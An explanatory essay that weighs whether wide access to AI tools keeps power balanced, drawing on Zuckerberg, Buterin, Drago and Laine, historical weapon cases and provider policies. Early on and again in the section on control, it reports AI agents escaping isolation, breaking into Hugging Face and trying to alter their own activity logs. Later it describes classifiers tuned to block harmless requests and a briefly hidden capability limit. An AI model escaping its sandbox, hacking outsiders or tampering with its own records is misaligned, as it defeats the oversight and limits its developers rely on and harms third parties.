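# Would spreading AI tools widely keep power balanced among people who use them?

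## What is the power concentration objection, and what must be true for wide access to answer it?

Augmentation is the use of AI to increase what a person can do while that person keeps making the decisions. Autonomous AI carries out a task over many steps without a person deciding or approving each one. The distinction is about as old as the field. In 1956 the organisers of the Dartmouth Workshop set out to describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart instead developed tools for "augmenting human intellect". *Participatory AI* (2025), which tells this history, treats the Dartmouth programme as a plan to replicate and eventually replace human intelligence, and Engelbart's as a plan to improve it.

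Augmentation has since gained supporters as a safety proposal. They argue that if people keep making the decisions, no machine with its own goals will be in a position to take those decisions away from them.

Chess offers a plain case of augmentation. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed opening some chess tournaments to teams of a human and a computer. He wanted to know what a person could do with a program that already beat almost everyone. In such a team, the program calculates far faster than the person, who picks the move.

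*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of AI acting autonomously. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents went beyond this task by coordinating over a makeshift message board, getting onto the internet without authorisation, breaking into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and trying to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

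Most real use falls somewhere between the chess team and the 1,200 agents, and the mix can shift quickly within a single organisation. Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of the company's approved code that AI had written rose from low single digits to over 80%. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed autonomously, under only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%. AI-written code still counts as augmentation when an engineer reads and understands it before accepting it, but not when the engineer approves it without reading, even though the organisation chart is the same in both cases.

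### The objection

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents augmentation as a pairing in which the machine makes up for human limits in memory, attention and data processing, while the human supplies judgement, creativity, empathy and ethical reasoning. The pairing can therefore be no more benign than the person using the machine.

Vinge encountered this problem more than thirty years ago. He had hoped that "intelligence amplification", which he defined broadly to include computer networks and direct links to the brain, would be a clearly safer route to superhuman ability than building an artificial mind, but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left people inclined to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be gentler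 than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also warned that one of his own proposals, software to help teams work together, would enforce the power of whoever made the rules if it were used in a political setting.

The power concentration objection, the modern form of that worry, is that augmentation is unsafe because a few augmented people could come to dominate the rest. The argument is that better tools change what people can do but not motives such as ambition, fear and loyalty to their own side. The gains will also be uneven, since some people will get the best tools first or have the most to use them on. Today, rivals, courts, colleagues and voters restrain ambitious people, but they can do so only while abilities are roughly equal. Existing checks, Chan and colleagues write, "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

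They are describing an extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their point about checks holds for any gap that large, whatever caused it. It does not show that a modest gap would do the same damage, and much of the dispute depends on how large the gap would be.

Making AI reliably obedient does nothing to answer the objection, because a person who hopes to dominate others has reason to want a tool that follows instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that harmful use may begin with a system that is working exactly as intended.

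The objection also doesn't depend on a coup or on anyone having bad intentions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes democracy as control in both directions. Voters constrain a government because they can remove it, while a government can constrain voters, for instance by restricting what they may say. If AI helps those in office more than it helps the people who might vote them out, power shifts toward those in office with no change to the constitution.

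Two studies give some idea of how widely people hold this worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found eight speakers who placed the danger in human misuse of AI instead of in autonomous AI, and seven who argued that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise. The 272 participants placed power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 AI risks over the next five years, and gave it a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions.

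That percentage needs careful handling because "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The category also mixes augmented rulers with rulers who command autonomous systems. Still, the study shows that the objection has serious support among people who work on AI.

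### Why power depends on relative ability

The sociologist Max Weber classically defined power as, roughly, the ability to get one's way even when others resist. That resistance separates power from ability in general. A farmer who doubles a harvest has twice as much food whatever the neighbours do, but a bidder who doubles a budget before an auction gains nothing if every other bidder does the same, because the same person wins the painting and pays twice as much for it. Hobbes had already argued in the seventeenth century, in *The Elements of Law*, that because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, only the excess of one over the other counts as power.

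Both the objection and the reply to it rely on the fact that power is relative. A small group can therefore become dangerous without anyone else becoming weaker in absolute terms. People could be healthier, richer and better informed than ever and still lose their say over how they live. By the same reasoning, even an enormous increase in abilities need not upset the balance of power, provided that it reaches everyone.

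Power depends on whom one needs as well as on relative ability. An employer with far more money than any worker still has to bargain if the work stops without the workers. Somebody who no longer needs other people's labour or consent has gained power over them, even if their own abilities have not changed.

To answer the objection, wide access to AI would have to keep any one person or group from getting its way against the combined resistance of everyone else. It would not have to make the world fair, because power can be balanced in this sense and still be very unequal. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that the three richest men in the world are together worth over $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost 6 billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world output,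 no company earns as much as 1% of it, and over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies.

### What people have access to

"Everyone has AI" can describe very different situations, depending on which models people can use and on what terms.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Chan and colleagues note that developers use systems that automate AI research internally first, and that much of this could happen without outsiders seeing it. So the public can have very good models and still not have the best ones. Cost also limits access to the best models. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the present with the 1970s, noting that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres rather than becoming smaller and more distributed. The post raises the possibility that the few parties able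 to afford such systems will capture all the economic value they generate, and warns that concentrated power could be the "default path".

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that runs on the provider's computers and receive its answers. The customer needs no special hardware and may get a model close to the frontier, but the provider can monitor, limit or end the use. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, lets businesses and users adjust many of the model's habits. A short list of prohibitions applies whatever the customer says, including bans on helping with mass-casualty weapons and with illegitimate seizures of extreme power. Few people would object to those particular limits, but they show that the provider sets the terms of use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*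 cites a 2025 estimate that just three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs.

Open weights are the numbers a model learned in training, published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model without asking the developer. A developer that regrets a release can stop publishing new versions, but existing copies will keep working. Users have to find their own computing power, and modifying the model may remove safeguards the developer built in.

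### The diffusion reply

The diffusion reply to the objection is that spreading AI use across many people, firms and countries lets augmented people check one another. Mark Zuckerberg makes this argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defends a related programme of decentralised defensive technology. Some people who take the objection seriously also partly support the idea. Chan and colleagues accept that diffusion could help preserve checks on power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to frontier AI to stay open to many parties within and across countries.

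The phrase "within and across" covers more and less ambitious versions of the reply. Several rival companies with frontier models might restrain one another while their customers have no leverage over any of them. Two well-armed states can be evenly balanced while the citizens of both have no say. The ambitious version, which is at issue here, holds that wide access protects ordinary people and the institutions they rely on.

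The reply is that AI tools spread widely, so no augmented person or group can dominate the rest. That conclusion follows only if seven other things are also true.

1. Users control the tools they use. If somebody else can switch off or restrict a person's AI in the middle of a dispute, that person has borrowed an ability and cannot count on it as a check.

2. Being somewhat behind does not mean losing. Developers have their newest models before anyone else does, so nearly everyone will trail someone, and second-best tools must still give people a reasonable chance of holding their own.

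3. The leader's advantage does not keep growing. A gap that people can live with this year offers no lasting protection if the leader can use the lead itself to widen it.

4. Defence can keep up with attack. Wide access equips aggressors along with their targets. If it costs far more to stop an attack than to mount one, equal tools leave everybody vulnerable, and frightened people may hand power to whoever promises to protect them.

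5. People gain comparably from the tools. The same model may be worth much more to someone who already has money, data, staff and expertise, in which case equal access makes unequal people more unequal.

6. Dispersed people can act together. The resistance that stops a would-be ruler is usually collective, and a million well-equipped individuals who cannot agree on a response may be no match for one organisation with a plan.

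7. The balance survives if one actor replaces its people with autonomous AI. Rulers and executives have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, any of whom might refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that advanced AI could remove that need, and augmenting everybody else does not restore it.

The first six conditions concern a world where people use AI as a tool, but the seventh and last concerns an actor who abandons augmentation while the rest keep to it. Defenders of augmentation cannot dismiss this problem, because they propose that people go on making the decisions, and nothing in that proposal binds anyone who would rather let machines make them.

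The seven conditions depend on one another and can be partly met, so a long list of them can make the argument look weaker than it is. Someone who treated them as independent and gave each a 90% chance of holding would give all seven together less than even odds (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). But if defence took far fewer resources than attack, people could tolerate being further behind. If the public could organise quickly, it would matter less that some individuals gained more than others. The dependence can also work against the reply. If the leader's advantage kept growing, a lag that was once harmless would decide the outcome.

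## What is the strongest case that wide access keeps power balanced?

Mark Zuckerberg made the case for wide access in a 6,500-word essay published on 10 August 2026 for Meta, the company he runs. He argues that people want incompatible things, so no AI system can serve everyone's values at once. A single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would have to favour some people over others, however well its makers designed it. He therefore thinks searching for one benevolent system is a mistake. He would instead give as many people and businesses as possible AI agents that pursue their owners' goals, and let those agents compete, as rival interests do in a market or under a democratic constitution. Having several developers whose models had different values would add another check.

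On this view, a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it to itself for safety creates the worst danger, because outsiders have no means of checking the developer's power. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others raise.

The main attraction of the argument for wide access is that it doesn't rely on anyone being trustworthy. A plan to give the best AI to one trustworthy government or company works only while that organisation and all its successors stay trustworthy. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) offers the Soviet Union as a warning. Marxist-Leninist theory called for a temporary concentration of power, but in practice this gave Stalin a stronger state with no incentive to give that power up. A world of many rivals can also go badly wrong,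 but it leaves somebody in a position to resist.

### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg illustrates the argument with thought experiments in which one party has superintelligent AI, and then everyone does.

If only one side in a lawsuit had a superintelligent lawyer, that side could win a case it deserved to lose. Zuckerberg expects that if everybody had one, courts would work more fairly and efficiently than they do now, when one side often has more skill and money. But neither side would have an advantage only if the lawyers were equally good and both sides could afford to run them equally hard. Even with the same model, a landlord could explore more arguments and file more motions than a tenant by paying for a thousand times as much computing.

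*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the efficiency half of this prediction. Winning a lawsuit often depends on having better lawyers than the other side, so when both sides become more productive, each has to do more work to get the same result. Two equally rich parties would remain evenly matched, with more paperwork. If one party is richer, the balance between them might change, because a litigant can also win by making the case too expensive for an opponent to continue.

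Something like this may have happened in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side hands over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search, but lawyers also used the growing volume of digital files to demand more from opponents and to overwhelm them with irrelevant material. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the increase was due to digitisation.

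The lawyer example works best where one side has no lawyer. More than 70% of defendants in American debt collection suits lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. An adequate AI lawyer could change the outcome of many of these cases even if it were much worse than the creditor's lawyer, provided that state rules against unlicensed legal practice allowed people to use it.

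In the cybersecurity example, one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost any computer. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses, and systems would end up safer than they are today. He points to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, and to Hugging Face, which relied on openly available models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

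Wide access keeps power balanced only if defenders do more with AI tools than attackers do, since both can use the same system to find a computer's weaknesses. Zuckerberg expects defenders will, because police, armed forces and others protecting against attacks will have more computing power to run the same models, and in some cases will have better models. He also wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access.

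That may be sensible security policy, but it makes access unequal and gives the state a standing advantage over its citizens. Yet the same essay lists government tyranny among the dangers and calls for a balance of power that favours individuals. Zuckerberg answers that a free society needs a government strong enough to enforce the law, and that people should face restrictions on their own AI only when truly necessary. Whether the state would keep to that arrangement depends at least as much on courts and elections as on the AI in people's hands.

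In the business example, a single company with superintelligence outcompetes all the others. Zuckerberg expects that if every company had it, the economy would be more dynamic and have many more small firms, because people could try out ideas without first raising money or building a large team. This requires less equality than a fair trial does, because trade can benefit both sides, while a lawsuit usually has a loser. For example, a baker with a decent AI accountant is better off even if a supermarket chain has a superb one.

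But being better off won't enable the baker to stand up to the chain. For that, small firms would need AI of similar quality and enough money to run it. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing power. Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation, objects in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power, not need, and that equal access to an agent doesn't give people equal power. Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead among AI developers "incredibly valuable". If a two-month lead matters that much between Meta and its competitors, it may also matter between companies that have the newest model and those that don't.

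### Why the powerful need other people

Zuckerberg expects competition to balance power once people have the tools. Vitalik Buterin is less confident that this will happen without help. In *Balance of power* (December 2025), he writes that people fear big government, big business and the mob, but also want the progress that powerful organisations bring. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so one might expect the largest to eventually control everything.

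Buterin credits two forces with keeping power balanced in the past. Large organisations waste effort on internal conflicts and communication, and their ideas, staff and inventions leak to competitors. He fears technology is weakening both forces. Automation lets a few people run an enormous operation, while proprietary software lets customers use a product without being able to study or change it. He concludes that societies should deliberately spread technology, and pairs this with d/acc, his programme of defensive technology, so that the spread doesn't leave everyone exposed to attack.

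Drago and Laine favour diffusion for a different reason. They compare advanced AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse institutions, and the usual explanation is that a government funded by oil has little need to tax its people, and so little reason to educate or listen to them. Industrial states, by contrast, need productive citizens, and companies need staff who could leave for a competitor. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this dependence gives ordinary people bargaining power. AI that could do everyone's work would put every government and company in the same position as the oil state.

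In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose a three-part remedy: "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". The first part is to avert catastrophes by building better defences against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI. They reason that a disaster would frighten governments into centralising the technology, so anyone who cares about liberty should want to prevent one. The second is to build AI that makes people more productive and get it into as many hands as possible. The third is to strengthen democratic institutions so that they can protect people as the economic value of their labour declines.

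In this plan, augmentation gives many different people time to earn money, build expertise and acquire a stake in the AI economy while people and AI do complementary work. Drago and Laine also borrow an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, which makes central control inefficient. A small business that could train a model further on its own data might keep an advantage over a distant company with a more powerful general model.

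This case for diffusion is stronger than Zuckerberg's in one respect, because it doesn't require equal tools. Nurses with mediocre AI still have leverage over a hospital that cannot run without nurses. But the case does require that people remain necessary, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that augmentation cannot guarantee this forever.

In April 2025 they thought that people had at least a few years, partly because the fastest-growing AI startup was Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. That estimate now looks optimistic for software, given how much of Anthropic's research and development AI already completes with little supervision. Work that involves physical tasks or personal trust may well take longer to automate, but the people with the most direct influence over AI are becoming replaceable early.

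Drago and Laine also worry about price. An AI worker that costs $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most individuals. Open models should push prices down, but a wealthy rival could then buy something better. Whether that matters depends on how much the extra intelligence helps. In a race to make a discovery, the slightly cleverer side may win everything. If the outcome depends on missing information, or on a system too chaotic to predict, more intelligence may add little. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that settles which situation is more typical. Drago has since acquired a commercial interest in the question. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) introduces him as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI.

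### Does history support the argument?

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades in the second. People could make muskets almost anywhere, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Rifles were more complicated but cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.

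Orwell allowed for exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also did not think that cheap weapons always lead to a stable balance. He thought an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

AI doesn't fit neatly into his rule because using a model costs little, while building a frontier model takes an enormous industrial effort. Open weights are the closest thing to a smuggled rifle, whereas the provider of a model available only through an API can block people from using it.

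The shift from bronze to iron weapons supports Orwell's argument. *The Intelligence Curse* recounts the explanation from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small chariot-riding elite, which dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry displaced the chariot elite, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Cheap metal probably wasn't the only cause. Rulers who fought with massed infantry also needed many more people on their side, a kind of dependence that Drago and Laine want to preserve.

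The longbow was cheap, easy to make and better than the crossbow, yet in late medieval Europe only England made it a mainstay of its army. In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, Allen and Leeson (2015) argue that the reason was the risk of rebellion. A ruler who adopted the longbow had to train large numbers of people to use it, and an ambitious noble might then organise those archers against the crown. They argue that England was stable enough to take the risk, while unstable France and Scotland stayed with the crossbow.

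Orwell was right that the longbow could threaten rulers, but its low price did not ensure that it spread. Rulers had the most to fear from it, and they decided whether to train people to use it. The rebels who stood to gain were nobles who could organise an army, which most archers could not do.

Firearms in West Africa are even harder to reconcile with the rule. In *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th century British slave trade in Africa*, Whatley (2012) studied what happened when the flintlock, the firing mechanism of the musket Orwell called democratic, arrived in societies facing a growing foreign demand for slaves. A later version of the work, *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2018), combined annual British trade figures with a database of slave voyages. When gunpowder imports rose above normal, slave exports increased. The additional slave exports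 then attracted more gunpowder for another two to three years.

To check that gunpowder in particular mattered, Whatley ran 17 tests that replaced it with imports of non-lethal goods, and the results supported the finding. Guns helped people capture slaves, and selling slaves brought in more guns. National trade figures don't show how evenly the weapons spread within each region, so this is not a clean test of what happens when everyone has the same weapon. It does show that a cheap weapon helped sustain a trade in human beings. The outcome depended on what people could gain by using the weapon against others, and on what they had to sell to get it.

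Communication and computing may be better comparisons for AI than weapons, but the evidence from them is thinner. Drago and Laine credit personal computers with turning computing from a tool of large bureaucracies into one that also helped startups challenge them. They offer this as a precedent but don't test it. Orwell recalled that people had expected radio to promote international understanding, but that it became a way to insulate one nation from another.

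The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes a more cautious historical argument in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, an essay written during the COVID-19 pandemic. He classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across many parts of the economy, like electricity or the combustion engine. Such technologies are hard to keep secret because companies and universities all over the world work on them. Stealth aircraft technology, by contrast, has few interested buyers and comes out of classified research. Knowing that a competitor has built something can also help others build it. Horowitz therefore expects being first to bring only a limited advantage in most uses of AI, but a larger one in specialised military systems that have no commercial equivalent.

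His own example of the aircraft carrier shows that power can still become unbalanced when the first-mover advantage is weak. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to spot targets for battleships, at which it already excelled. The American and Japanese navies saw the carrier as a mobile airfield. Britain lost its lead because the United States made better use of the invention, reorganising its navy around carriers in the Second World War.

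Horowitz also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning programs that do one thing, such as play the board game Go. He warned that a general system, able to write other algorithms and operate in many fields, would give its first owner a substantial advantage. The leading models of 2026 do write software and work in many fields, so his reassurance applies less well to them. Part of his forecast has still held up. Zuckerberg reports that AI developers copy one another's innovations within months. But Horowitz was writing about the balance between countries and between companies, not between them and ordinary people.

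### Who holds AI and whether anyone can control it

In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg turns AI safety into a question of who holds the technology and neglects whether anyone can control it. He points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and to an Anthropic model that had also hacked outsiders during routine evaluations. He sees no sense in responding to such events by improving the models faster and immediately giving them to more people. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had called on the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

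Newton also notes that the proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. They include faster data centre construction, looser limits on training data and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Newton is not disinterested either, and discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta. The point about control stands regardless of who makes it, and the diffusion reply needs an answer to it, because people with AI tools can check one another only if they, rather than the tools, determine what the tools do.

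Newton also complains that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would handle a harm that people cannot correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Checks and balances mostly work by people pushing back after someone oversteps. Zuckerberg does propose limits on producing and distributing dangerous physical materials, along with faster approval of new treatments. But he would adjust the strategy on access to the models themselves if harmful examples began to emerge. That approach is reasonable for fraud, where the early cases are small, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions.

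Zuckerberg responds to concerns about control by arguing that people will adopt personal agents en masse only if the agents are aligned, meaning that they share their users' goals and values. People will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them. He concludes that if billions of people are using these agents and scrutinising what they do, developers must have solved the alignment problem.

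Popularity is weak evidence that a product serves its users well. Newton describes Meta's existing apps as hugely profitable but more tolerated than admired. Brandtzaeg cites research linking heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness and emotional dependence, though this doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. Everyday use also exposes common faults more reliably than rare, catastrophic ones. Customers cannot scrutinise a model that its developer is still running internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

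## Does using AI through a provider give people power of their own?

Most people who use AI don't have a copy of the model. They use it through an app or an API, and it runs on someone else's computers. The diffusion reply holds only if users control their tools, which depends on what a provider can do to its customers and what would stop it.

### Development, hosting and control

AI can be concentrated in one sense and widely spread in another. The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates developing leading models, running them for customers, and controlling what they do. For example, a few companies could develop all the best models while hundreds of others host them under licence. Even if a few companies did all the hosting, billions of users could decide what the models work on. The essay judged that development was becoming concentrated, and that hosting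 probably was too, but that control was still fairly diffuse because users were choosing the tasks.

One reader objected that users depend on the company that develops or hosts the models, which can cut everyone else off, and expected companies to do so once AI began to advance very fast. The respondent compared AI with Amazon's cloud business. Amazon has the final say over its servers, but it depends on customers' fees and could not use all the machines itself, so it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could bind an AI host more tightly, as they bind a bank that holds other people's money. The respondent conceded that a government could nationalise AI, which would mean that control had never been as diffuse as it looked.

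Buterin's complaint that proprietary software lets people use a tool without giving them control over it also applies to hosted AI. When a factory bought a steam engine, its mechanics could take the engine apart, repair it and perhaps learn to build a better one. A company that buys access to a chatbot gets answers, sometimes extremely good ones, but its engineers cannot examine the model's inner workings or keep it running if the provider stops offering it.

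Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, raised this problem with Zuckerberg's plan on the day it came out. According to Shimabukuro, who collected the early responses, Goertzel shared the goal but held that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, people get access but Meta keeps the power. Goertzel called this "home ownership in a company town". The residents of such a town may be equal to one another, but the company can still evict any of them. Zuckerberg has promised private modes that even Meta will be unable to read, which would prevent Meta from spying on users but not from cutting off their access.

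Goertzel's point matters less when the provider has no reason to care who wins a dispute. If a tenant and a landlord use the same provider's model to argue over a deposit, for example, the model helps the tenant as much as it would if she owned it. Her lack of control over the model becomes dangerous when her opponent is the provider, or somebody who can give the provider orders. The power concentration objection is about the few people in that position.

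### What a provider can do to a user

A provider's most ordinary power is setting the price. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists a price of $5 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that the company's strongest model reads and $30 for every million it writes. The weakest model in the series costs a fifth as much. Customers with less money can still use AI at these prices, but they get a weaker model or less work from the strongest one.

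Providers also refuse tasks, including many harmless ones. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, alongside its Claude models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes the model harder to trick. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. OpenAI can pause an answer midway while a larger model reviews the conversation, and then withhold the answer.

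Providers keep records to catch misuse. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could study jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Suspicious activity on an OpenAI account can trigger a review of the account's other conversations. This is understandable, but it means that journalists and opposition parties who use these models leave a record of their work on the provider's computers.

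A provider can also change a model while customers are relying on it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of effort Claude put into answering. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, said the change was a response to users' complaints that Claude used too many tokens per task. Many other users complained that Anthropic had not drawn their attention to the change, and some suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic has denied degrading its models to cope with demand.

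Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls decisions like these "private governance". They are legally private, but for customers who cannot negotiate, they work much like public rules. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. On this view, big companies are not a problem in themselves. A customer who can quickly switch to an equally good competitor has little to fear from an arbitrary refusal.

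### A limit that users could not see

In June 2026, Anthropic briefly adopted a policy of weakening its model for some users without telling them. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which described the model's tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that Fable 5 would give poorer help to people who appeared to be developing frontier language models, for example by building training infrastructure. Willison (2026), a software developer, preserved the original wording: the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

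Anthropic openly sent risky requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Somebody asking for help with a frontier language model would get an answer from Fable 5, with no way of knowing that Anthropic had weakened the model. The methods, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

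Anthropic had different reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) expresses concern about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as Anthropic's with weaker safeguards. The terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic thought classifiers would stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

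Keeping the safeguard hidden let Anthropic release the model sooner. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company could also aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and interrupt very few legitimate users.

AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that by the next day the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic then changed the policy so that flagged requests in its apps go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, while flagged requests through the API are, by default, refused with a reason. It kept the restriction on frontier development but stopped hiding it.

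This doesn't answer Andy Konwinski's main complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and doesn't want unconditional openness. But he fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a few private companies let them. Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to Anthropic, and thinks a developer can legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models as long as it does so openly.

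Both can be right. Companies don't normally owe their competitors help, but this product is also a research tool, and Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier work. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticized this at the time.

The episode also weakens the argument that a host cannot afford to turn on its customers. Amazon would ruin its cloud business by evicting everyone, but a provider that restricts 0.03% of its traffic loses very little revenue. It could weaken its model for one newspaper or trade union and lose just as little. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to do this.

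Bad publicity restrained Anthropic more than lost revenue did, since it changed the policy in about a day. But the critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had published it. A provider that meant harm would keep its policy secret, and a customer who gets a slightly poor answer cannot easily tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

### An order from the government

Everyone lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its more restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It said it was withdrawing a product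 deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, though it named the models it had tested.

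The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Customers' contracts did not keep the model running, because the law required Anthropic to cut them off. The comparison with a bank account still holds, but it is less reassuring than it was meant to be, because governments can freeze bank accounts too. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

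Users still had alternatives because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. Competition protects people from a single provider that treats them badly, but it protects them less from a government with influence over all the providers.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, it initially limited the model to a small group of "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud. For a few days, the public could not use either company's newest flagship model.

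OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer systems. It accepted a short preview because it saw this as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

People outside the United States are more exposed still, because they cannot vote for the government that gives the orders. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

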